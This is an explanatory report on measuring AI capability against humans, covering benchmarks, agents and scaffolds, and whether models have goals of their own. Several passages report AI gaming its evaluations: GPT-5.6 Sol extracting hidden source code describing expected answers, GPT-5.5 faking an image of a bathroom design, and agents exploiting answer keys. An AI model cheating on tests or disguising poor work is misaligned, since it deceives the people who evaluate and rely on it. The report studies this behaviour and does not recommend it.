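Even the 99.9% score does not amount to surpassing humans on every task. With maximum reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. On the other 4% it did no better than that tester, who was an ordinary member of the public. The baseline is higher than it sounds because it excludes anyone who failed to finish a level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games.

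The result also provides little evidence about how well models see, because they receive each frame of the games as text, while people see pictures. And the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which is one reason ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Tests of agents often have similar weaknesses. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes earlier work which found that such tests fail to account for differences in scaffolds and costs, and seldom detect when an agent exploits a shortcut. An agent that finds the answer key can get a perfect score without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

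### Whole paid projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than most tests to ordinary work. Scale Labs, which built it with the Center for AI Safety, collected projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork. Each of the 240 projects in the index consists of a client's brief, the files needed to do the job and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and three trained evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

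When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, so the best current score may well be higher. Fable 5 succeeded on about 38 of the 240 projects. If the 240 were a random sample of similar freelance work, Fable 5's true success rate would probably be between 12% and 21%.

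Models can do well on hard exams and still fail five projects in six, partly because a project succeeds only if every important part of it does. A client won't accept a video that stops halfway through, for example. An agent that gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time, independently, would average 95% on an exam that graded each step separately, but it would get all twenty right only 36% of the time.

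The projects also demand things that exams rarely test. An agent has to choose and operate professional software, produce files that open, and keep a house's design consistent between views. Scale Labs analysed failures by the 2025 agents and found that 45.6% involved poor quality and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as truncated videos. Some failures had more than one cause. To try to rule out a poor set-up as the cause, the Center for AI Safety gives each agent up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional applications and a second agent that criticises the work before submission.

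AI also struggled to judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about the overall success rate of earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. Catching this requires opening the 3D file and looking at the geometry, which is the kind of computer work that agents are still bad at.

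Human judges are the obvious solution for current models, but they would be less reliable for the hypothetical model, because it surpasses people at judging too. An experienced lawyer might reject its legal strategy as a blunder when it was better than anything she could have devised. A tester can partly get round this by looking at outcomes, such as whether the strategy wins the case, but that takes years and the result depends a lot on luck.

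A perfect score on the index wouldn't show that a model surpasses humans at all remote work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could automate whole digital professions. The index excludes projects that involve dealing directly with clients or evaluating results over a long period, so the kettle company's four-month launch, with its calls from journalists and its sales figures, wouldn't qualify. The index also compares each agent with only the freelancer who did the job, who is presumably competent but unlikely to be the best in the world.

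### Measuring a jagged profile

Astra's near-perfect mathematics and its failure on most professional workflows are an example of a jagged profile. Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure how jagged a model is. For each task *i*, the tester takes the model's score *x*ᵢ, the human average μᵢ and the human standard deviation σᵢ, and calculates

*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ.

This is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person, or the average expert if the tester prefers. She then caps the values at limits such as 3 and −3, so that a few extreme results don't outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the capped values.

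Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two older Google models and only two tasks, the AIME mathematics competition and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. People averaged 64.2% on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, so its *z* was −1.02.

| Model | *z* for mathematics | *z* for visual puzzles | Average | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
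| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better on both tasks, and it is less jagged because it improved more where it had been weak. The two columns aren't quite comparable, since the mathematics baseline comes from experts.

The average can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro's is above zero even though the model is worse than most people at the puzzles. *J* doesn't measure whether a model surpasses humans either, because a model that is exactly one standard deviation below the average person at everything has a *J* of zero. The hypothetical model has to be judged by the lowest *z* in its whole profile, which a random sample is most likely to miss.

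The limit of 3 is also too low for a profile to show that a model beats the best human at anything, or by how much. About one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the average, so a model that reaches the limit might still be worse than millions of people. The profile could still help people avoid a model's weak spots, as intended, but a tester investigating superintelligence would have to raise or remove the limit.

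Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people have jagged abilities too, since nobody is equally good at everything. They therefore call a model jagged only if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. A model that was bad at exactly the things people find hard would count as smooth.

Some researchers conclude from this unevenness that there is no single threshold for AI to cross. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that a definition requiring expert performance on *all* tasks is still coherent. A system with uneven abilities does not meet it until its weakest ability is above the human level.

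Random draws are bad at finding rare weaknesses, so a tester would do better to search for them deliberately. She could give the public access to the model and pay anyone who finds a text, audio or visual task on which some person reliably beats it. People who wanted the model to fail would then choose the tasks, and they could start with work that has defeated earlier systems, such as transcribing music. If nobody had claimed the money after a year, that wouldn't prove that the model surpassed humans on every task, but it would be much better evidence than 300 wins on randomly chosen tasks.

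## Whether mastering every digital task already brings the ability to act

Most of the disagreement about the hypothetical model is about whether answering and acting are separate abilities. If surpassing humans on every text, audio and visual task enables a model to run a company, then the model already meets the requirement that a superintelligence be an agent. But that requirement matters a lot if a model could excel at all these tasks and still be unable to get anything done.

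### What a remote worker does

A remote worker takes in and produces only text, sound and images. A program can record her mouse movements and key presses as text, such as "click at 412, 280". Some remote workers run companies, negotiate contracts or spend years on a single piece of research. If the hypothetical model does every task with these inputs and outputs better than the best person, it does these jobs better too.

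AI researchers often measure AI against this worker. AISafety.info describes Ajeya Cotra's "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs, as an example of AI powerful enough to transform society. The AI Futures Project's test for whether AI matches top experts is whether it can automate 95% of remote jobs.

The remote-worker argument works only if long jobs count as tasks. AISafety.info also describes Richard Ngo's scale, which rates an AI by how long the tasks it can do would take a person. A "1-second AGI" can do most things that take a person a second, such as recognising an object in a picture, while a "1-month AGI" can develop new apps and review scientific papers. The argument fails for a 1-hour AGI but works for the hypothetical model, whose tasks can last years.

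Part of a remote worker's job is to notice problems and act on them without waiting for instructions, for example by calling a supplier who has stopped replying. This initiative therefore belongs on a list of her tasks, though a critic might say that no such list captures it. The critic can still point out that somebody gave the model the job. That is also true of most employees, although they chose to apply, and it matters only if a superintelligence needs goals of its own.

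In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, seems to treat acting as something extra in his description of "powerful AI". He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It has the interfaces of a person working virtually, "including text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access", and uses them more skilfully than the most capable humans. Amodei separately adds that it "does not just passively answer questions". People can give it tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it does them on its own as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when it needs to. He repeats the whole definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

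He doesn't explain why he lists autonomy separately. The things he says the system can do through its interfaces already include ordering materials and directing experiments, and directing an experiment takes more than answering one question. Perhaps he only wanted to correct readers who were picturing a chatbot. He may also have thought that a system could excel at each remote operation and still need someone to assign the next one. In that case, autonomy adds the skill to keep a long job on course and a setup that lets the system continue without prompting. The hypothetical model has the skill by definition, and ordinary software can supply the setup.

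### How a scaffold turns answers into actions

That software, called the scaffold, carries out the model's instructions and reports the results to it. A programmer first describes the available tools, for example that the model can send an email by writing "SEND", an address and a message. The scaffold gives the model this description along with the job and the record, then checks the model's reply for a request in the agreed form. The loop repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the loop reaches a limit on time or money.

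Two additions make the loop suitable for a four-month launch. One is a timer that makes the scaffold run the model every morning, even if no message has arrived, so the model can notice that a retailer hasn't replied. The other is a set of notes, because the record will eventually be longer than the model can read at once.

A competent programmer could write a basic version of the loop in an afternoon, and it would contain nothing specific to kettles. The same loop around a weak model would produce a weak agent, so nearly all the skill in running the launch comes from the model. The hypothetical model could also write the loop, since code is text. Somebody would still have to start the program and give it an email account.

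Scaffolds matter for existing models. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on what its scaffold let it remember. But a good scaffold mostly removes obstacles, much as a filing cabinet helps a marketing director do her job without being the source of her intelligence.

Lassiter and Bent organise tests of agents along five dimensions, which help to show what the loop adds. The second and third columns apply these dimensions to the kettle launch.

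| Dimension | In the kettle launch | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | writing to shops and reading their replies | the scaffold's tools and the model's choice between them |
| Learning and adaptation | changing the sales pitch after three refusals | the model, using the scaffold's record |
| Autonomy | sending emails that nobody has approved | the company's permission |
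| Goal-directed behaviour | moving the date because the factory is late | the model, working towards an aim the company set |
| Temporal coherence | not promising two shops the same exclusive deal | the model and its notes |

Only autonomy comes from neither the model nor its software.

AI companies don't agree on how much a model has to control to count as an agent. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", whereas Anthropic requires the model to direct its own process and its use of tools. Suppose a program prompts a model for a price, a list of shops and an advertisement, always in that order, and publishes the results. That might be an agent under OpenAI's definition, but it isn't one under Anthropic's, because a programmer fixed the order. The hypothetical model could be used in a fixed sequence like this or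 direct its own process.

### A hundred steps in a row

Small mistakes add up over a long job, as they can in the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the job, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 99.9% success per step, it is about 90%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
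|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

People get through long jobs because they catch most of their mistakes in time to fix them. Checking its work can help an agent as much as a tenfold improvement in accuracy. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them does as well as one that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and repairs none.

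A model can outperform a person on short tasks and still do worse on long ones if it doesn't correct its mistakes. Suppose a marketing director is running a product launch with 100 steps. She makes a mistake on 2% of steps but repairs 95% of those mistakes, so only 0.1% of her steps go wrong for good and she completes the launch about 90% of the time. A model that makes mistakes on only 1% of steps but never repairs them completes the launch about 37% of the time.

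A model that surpassed humans only at short tasks might therefore be a poor agent. To beat her at the whole launch, the hypothetical model must either check its own work well or be so accurate that it rarely needs to.

The gap between having skills and being able to act has shown up in practice. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes AI agents' uneven usefulness more to trouble stringing actions together than to a lack of the skill or knowledge needed for single steps.

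### How long a task AI agents can complete

METR has tried to measure this directly. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled people first do each task, and the typical time they need becomes the task's length. METR then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

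The steps of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR has in mind something like repairing a complicated program where each fix reveals a new problem. Completing such a task is close to what people mean when they say that a superintelligence must be able to act over time.

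The most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If the doubling continued, the length would reach a working year in about 20 months.

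That extrapolation assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by re-analysing METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

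Performance on long tasks is also hard to measure. In January METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the new set was already nearly too easy for the best models, and from May METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update was meant to fix this.

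When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model tried to cheat more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. This counts against the claim that AI can't act, since exploiting a test in this way takes some initiative.

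METR's results also don't fit well with the assumption that mistakes are independent. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If it had been making random mistakes at a steady rate, its results on tasks of similar length would have been much more alike. Some long tasks seem to contain a step that a given model can't do at all, so running it again doesn't help.

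### From tidy tasks to real jobs

METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's work. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The tasks need little background knowledge, so the fair comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer. Most jobs require dealing with other people and doing things that no program can score.

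The November update tested some work of that kind, with much weaker results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that companies train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which is harder when success is vague or takes months to appear, as with choosing a research direction.

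Records from inside AI companies also show a gap. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time when launching them. These are large gains in seven months, but the agents still failed about two thirds of the longer tasks, which an employer would probably not accept from a person.

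Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such records to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Others have extended METR's trend and estimated lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap is expected, because a specialist who knows the project works much faster than METR's testers, perhaps by a factor of ten. Companies may also give their agents harder or vaguer tasks as the agents improve. Even so, it is hard to explain the whole gap this way.

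Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reached a similar result on a smaller scale. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

So people who distrust the remote-worker argument are right that, in existing systems, skill at tidy digital tasks doesn't reliably bring skill at running things. But every failure here is at a text, audio or visual task, so these failures don't show that the hypothetical model would be unable to act.

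### Superhuman ability without an agent

Several writers have described systems that would be superhuman without being agents. In his 2014 book, Bostrom, whose definition of superintelligence is the most cited, distinguishes an oracle from a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next, and from a sovereign, which pursues broad aims with an open-ended mandate. He treats all three as possible forms of superintelligence, so he didn't think that a superintelligence had to act on its own. Forecasters have since made predictions specifically about a superintelligent oracle.

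Bostrom also doubts that tools, software that isn't meant to be an agent, would be as safe as they sound. A program that searches very thoroughly for a solution might find one that nobody intended, and the search might start to involve agent-like planning.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the most developed alternative. Drexler thinks that discussions of superintelligence model it on an idealised human decision-maker, a single mind with goals. He proposes thinking about services instead. A translation service might become far better than any translator without having any goals, and the same could happen in engineering design, medical advice and programming. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could keep growing until it covered nearly every task. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". Agents would be one kind of product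 within it, which people could use where they were useful.

Under this model, the kettle company might buy a forecast from one service, advertisements from another and a legal check from a third, while the marketing director decides what to do with them. None of these services runs the launch, but the whole arrangement might outperform any company that exists today. Drexler describes such a collection as "superintelligent-level", so he too thinks superhuman ability is possible without a superhuman agent.

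But someone can join the services together. If one service is good at deciding which other services to use, and the director always accepts its recommendation, she effectively has an agent. Drexler accepts that individual services can be agents, and he lists the conditions for avoiding unintended agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study. His model best describes how people might choose to organise very capable AI, and it's less clear that it describes a different kind of ability.

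Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposes something similar on safety grounds. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories to account for the data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would estimate their own uncertainty. It could help human researchers, or estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm so that a safeguard could block it. The paper sets out a design rather than a finished system, so it doesn't show how capable a Scientist AI would be compared with an agent built from the same resources. Bengio has since founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

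A sufficiently good Scientist AI would be easy to turn into an agent, at least in principle. A user managing a launch could describe its current state and ask which email, sent now, would give it the best chance of success. A scaffold could send that email, record the reply and ask again. The system would only answer questions about probabilities, but together with the scaffold it would be running the launch. Its builders could prevent this by limiting what people may ask it or connect to it. Those limits would be good precautions, but they wouldn't change how much the system knows.

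### Whether tools turn into agents

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people are unlikely to leave such systems as tools, partly because having a person read a tool's advice and act on it is slow and expensive. A kettle company whose director approves every email may lose orders to a rival that lets its model reply to retailers overnight.

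The other part of the argument is that agency makes a machine more intelligent, so a pure tool will always be somewhat behind an agent. To answer well, a system has to decide what to look up, which calculation to run, how long to keep thinking and when to ask for more data. These decisions are actions, so a system that learns to choose its actions well should also become better at answering.

If Gwern is right, the hypothetical model probably already behaves like an agent while answering. When a company asks for a launch plan, the model might run a hundred searches, test three prices on last year's sales figures and throw away two drafts before it replies. The company sees only the final answer, so the model looks like an oracle. It would then be strange to say that the model becomes superintelligent only when it is allowed to send emails itself.

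Drexler disagrees about the economic pressure. He argues that AI creates value by providing services, that human oversight is often useful in its own right, and that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. A marketing director may have a machine write 400 emails and still want to set the price herself. He also argues that people can guide and monitor AI research without approving each step, so keeping them involved needn't slow it much.

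The evidence so far partly supports both of them. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of AI agents had reached $2,400 at list prices by October, 62% more than in September, which is roughly what Gwern would have expected. But an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up came from people using AI as a research assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that human researchers remained in control, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Both accounts concern AI companies, whose staff are unusually keen and skilled users of agents.

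Gwern's economic argument predicts what people will do with a very capable model. Even if every company turned its model into an agent within a week, that would be little evidence about whether the model was superintelligent during that week. His argument about intelligence is more relevant to the definition, but it is about how to build a system that gives the best answers. The hypothetical model already gives better answers than any person, regardless of how its builders achieved this.

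### Work that needs a body

The hypothetical model's description leaves out physical work such as bricklaying, but it seems to cover such work when it is done through robots. A robot arm can take instructions as text, and a camera can send back images. Controlling the arm through typed commands is then a task in text and images, so the model must be better at it than any person.

However, this only guarantees that the model beats a person who controls the same arm with the same typed commands. Even an excellent bricklayer would build a terrible wall that way, but she might easily beat the model if she used a trowel instead. The description of the hypothetical model does not include any comparison with people who can use their bodies.

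How close it came would depend largely on the equipment. A good enough force sensor could convey some of what a surgeon feels through her fingers to the model as text, such as "2.3 newtons". Speed is a harder problem, because a cup that falls from a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, which may be too short for the scaffold to send a picture, wait for the model's answer and pass it to the arm. Engineers can get round this by having a small, fast program control the robot's movements while the larger model decides what the robot should do. The hypothetical model could write that program, and Amodei suggests that his powerful AI could in theory even design robots for itself.

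The model could also direct people. Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that runs experiments by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people which experiments to do, as a senior scientist does with graduate students. We credit a site manager with building a house even if she laid none of the bricks, but we don't call her a good bricklayer for it. Similarly, a model could deserve credit for experiments that people carry out at its direction, but this wouldn't show that it has their manual skills.

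A model that directs others still faces the delays of the physical world. A human scientist faces the same delays, so they limit what the model can achieve without making it less intelligent than the scientist.

How much a model's lack of a body matters depends on the definition of superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 definition covers only cognitive performance, and a model that can plan a wall, inspect it and tell the bricklayer what she did wrong has most of the cognitive skill needed to build one. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform people in virtually all domains of human activity, and a model that always needs people to do the physical work might not meet that requirement.

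## What forming its own goals would add

"Forming goals" can mean four different things, and any long task already requires most of them. This matters because someone could accept that the hypothetical model acts superbly but object that it only works towards other people's goals, whereas a superintelligence would form its own. In the kettle launch, for example, the company supplies the aim. In the table below, a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and a sub-goal is something it wants only as a step towards something else.

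| What "forming goals" might mean | At the kettle company | Does a long task require it? | Could the hypothetical model lack it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a goal someone else set | trying to sell the kettle because the company asked | yes | no |
| Devising sub-goals | deciding to win over the three largest retailers first | yes | no |
| Keeping a goal | still working towards the launch in week twelve | yes, until the task ends | only from one task to the next |
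| Choosing a final goal nobody assigned | wanting people to throw away fewer kettles, whatever that does to sales | no | yes |

A model that approached retailers only when someone suggested it, or lost sight of the launch in week seven, would do worse than a good marketing director, so it wouldn't fit the description. A model that did fit could still have no aim that outlasts a job. It might work hard to sell kettles for one customer on Monday, and on Tuesday work equally hard for another to persuade people to keep their old ones, whereas a person who cared about waste would probably refuse one of those jobs.

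Choosing a final goal is easy to confuse with devising a sub-goal. Someone at the company who proposes making toasters because they would earn more has found a new way to make money, which is a sub-goal. The model would do this better than her if the company asked it how to make more money. It could even choose final goals on request. If the owner set up a charity and asked which cause it should serve, the model would have to give a better answer than any person, insofar as one answer is better than another. So the model can lack only a tendency to adopt final goals unasked, which is a disposition rather than a capability.

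### What it takes to have a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has goals, in the only sense that matters, if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals and expecting it to do whatever would serve those goals. He called this taking the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program usually can't read its code, but she can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. The hypothetical model would easily meet this test, since the best way to guess its next email to a retailer is to assume that it wants the kettle to sell.

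This may be too generous, because a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves just as if it wanted to stop the water. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use the rock to argue for a stricter, causal account in which an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The rock wouldn't act differently if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

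Their simplest example of an agent is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is a 90% chance that cheese is in the right-hand square and a 10% chance that it is in the left-hand one, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Setting off to the right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and setting off to the left gets it 30% of the time. If the mouse learns that the chances for the cheese have been swapped, it should start going left. It should also go left if those chances stay the same but the ice starts making it slip the wrong way three-quarters of the time. A mouse that adapts like this goes right because that gets it the cheese.

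An ordinary thermostat fails the test because it would work the same way even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where engineers train a system by trial and error with rewards, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished system, because its rule for choosing actions no longer changes.

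That seems to exclude the hypothetical model if engineers freeze its weights after training. But Kenton and colleagues also remark that we can easily inform people about a change by telling them, and we can tell a model too. Suppose retailers start to treat discounts as a sign of faulty stock. A model that read about this and kept offering discounts would do worse than a human, so the hypothetical model must adapt to what it reads, even if its weights never change.

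The causal account also offers a way to tell final goals from sub-goals. One can break the link between a goal and what it is supposed to lead to, then see whether the system still pursues it. If the model stops seeking press coverage when the company tells it that coverage no longer affects sales, then coverage was only a sub-goal. The test is hard to run on someone's deepest aims, but it doesn't require looking inside the system.

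Neither account addresses where a goal came from. The mouse didn't choose to like cheese, and people didn't choose to dislike pain. If a goal is an agent's own only when nothing outside the agent produced it, humans may not have goals of their own either.

### How fully models pursue the goals people give them

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

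GD = (*R* − *R*₀)/(*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result it would get if it used its abilities fully. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, which are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model's measuring skill would let it reach 17 and it reaches 16, its score is 0.5.

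The model may measure each block any number of times, but the readings contain random errors, so a careful builder would measure each block several times. To estimate *R*\*, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to find the height of one block. They then simulated the towers that a builder with that accuracy would make. Other tasks required the model to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random Wikipedia passages interrupted it.

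None of the eight models fully used its abilities on the tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, although it wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still didn't fully use its abilities.

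The score was fairly consistent for each model across tasks and didn't closely track how well the model performed. It measures how much of its ability a model uses, so a weak model that uses all of its ability scores 1 and a strong model that uses only part scores less. The hypothetical model could therefore get a low score for goal-directedness and still surpass humans on every task, if half its ability were enough to beat the best person at each. The experiment was limited to a single toy environment, though, and Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length because those kept making up the environment's replies.

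A system can also appear to pursue a goal when it is mostly following cues. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced agents' task descriptions with "xxxx" partway through a job, leaving their earlier steps in view. The agents often kept acting, some even after noting that the task was missing. Continuing can be reasonable, as when a new employee inherits a half-packed box and finishes packing it. But the result is a reason not to infer a goal from a few sensible-looking actions.

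Evidence on whether AI agents can keep to a goal is mixed. *Technical Report* (2025) measured "goal drift", or how far agents strayed from their original instructions, over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted more in long jobs that forced them to adapt while something pushed them towards a competing goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer agents running a fictional hedge fund stuck to the goal of maximising profit under similar pressure. However, when they started from a record containing the work of weaker agents that had already drifted, they often adopted the wrong goal and failed to correct it. People who inherit a badly run project do this too, but the hypothetical model would have to do it less than people do.

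### Whether models have preferences nobody gave them

All of these experiments give the model its goal. Testing whether a model has goals of its own is harder, and the main method is to look for consistent patterns in its choices.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, then fitted a utility function, which gives each event a number so that the preferred event in a pair tends to have the higher one. This works only if the choices are consistent. A model's preferences form a cycle if it picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

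Larger models were also more likely to act on their rankings. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Some rankings were ones no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly.

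Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in AI. Two studies from June 2026 dispute different parts of this conclusion. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found equally orderly choices in seven newer models. Rankings fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4% of the others. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that if the work won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. A panel of other models compared the results without knowing which outcome had been promised for each.

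When models worked toward an outcome they ranked highly, their work won 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. They could do better, because when they were directly urged to try hard, their work won 76.8% of comparisons against work done under the ordinary prompt. So a model may rank one outcome far above another without working any harder to bring it about.

This is strong but not conclusive evidence against treating the rankings as motives in the ordinary sense. A conscientious translator who loves dogs and dislikes cats might translate equally well for a dog charity and a cat charity. Some consequences also did matter, since work that would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated consequence. Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the lower win rate may reflect a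 trained aversion more than a goal the models formed themselves.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that the rankings are as orderly as they look. They argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, and that someone who really prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They used Mazeika and colleagues' statements to build 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement running from worse to better. A ladder about a new medicine, for instance, might start with one that slightly eases a disease and end with one that cures it. Models chose between each version and the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

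| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason first made a large difference, but the biggest model was less consistent than the middle one. This contradicts Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with scale, at least within this family of three. The rest of the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because two arbitrary events usually differ a lot in value and are easy to rank, while neighbouring versions on a ladder may differ only slightly. The test is also strict, since choosing one version 10 times out of 20 and the next version 9 times counts as a failure.

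Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem when models estimate what other people want. If a shopper would pay £40 for a kettle and £25 for a toaster, she should want £15 to swap the kettle for the toaster, but models' estimates aren't consistent in this way. Estimating a customer's preferences is a text task, so this inconsistency is a failure of skill, and the hypothetical model would have to do better than people. Inconsistency in the model's own preferences would not be the same kind of failure, because people's choices are often inconsistent and we don't think this shows that they are unintelligent.

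A more direct test is to give a model nothing to do. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), a scaffold repeatedly ran Claude and GPT-5 models with a lasting memory and a prompt that stated they had no external task and included the phrase "can do what you want". But the prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore. In effect, the experimenters assigned the broad aim and left the agent to pick sub-goals. This seems difficult to avoid completely, since a model produces nothing until it receives an input, and any input is likely to suggest something to do.

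### When a model fails, is it pursuing the wrong goal?

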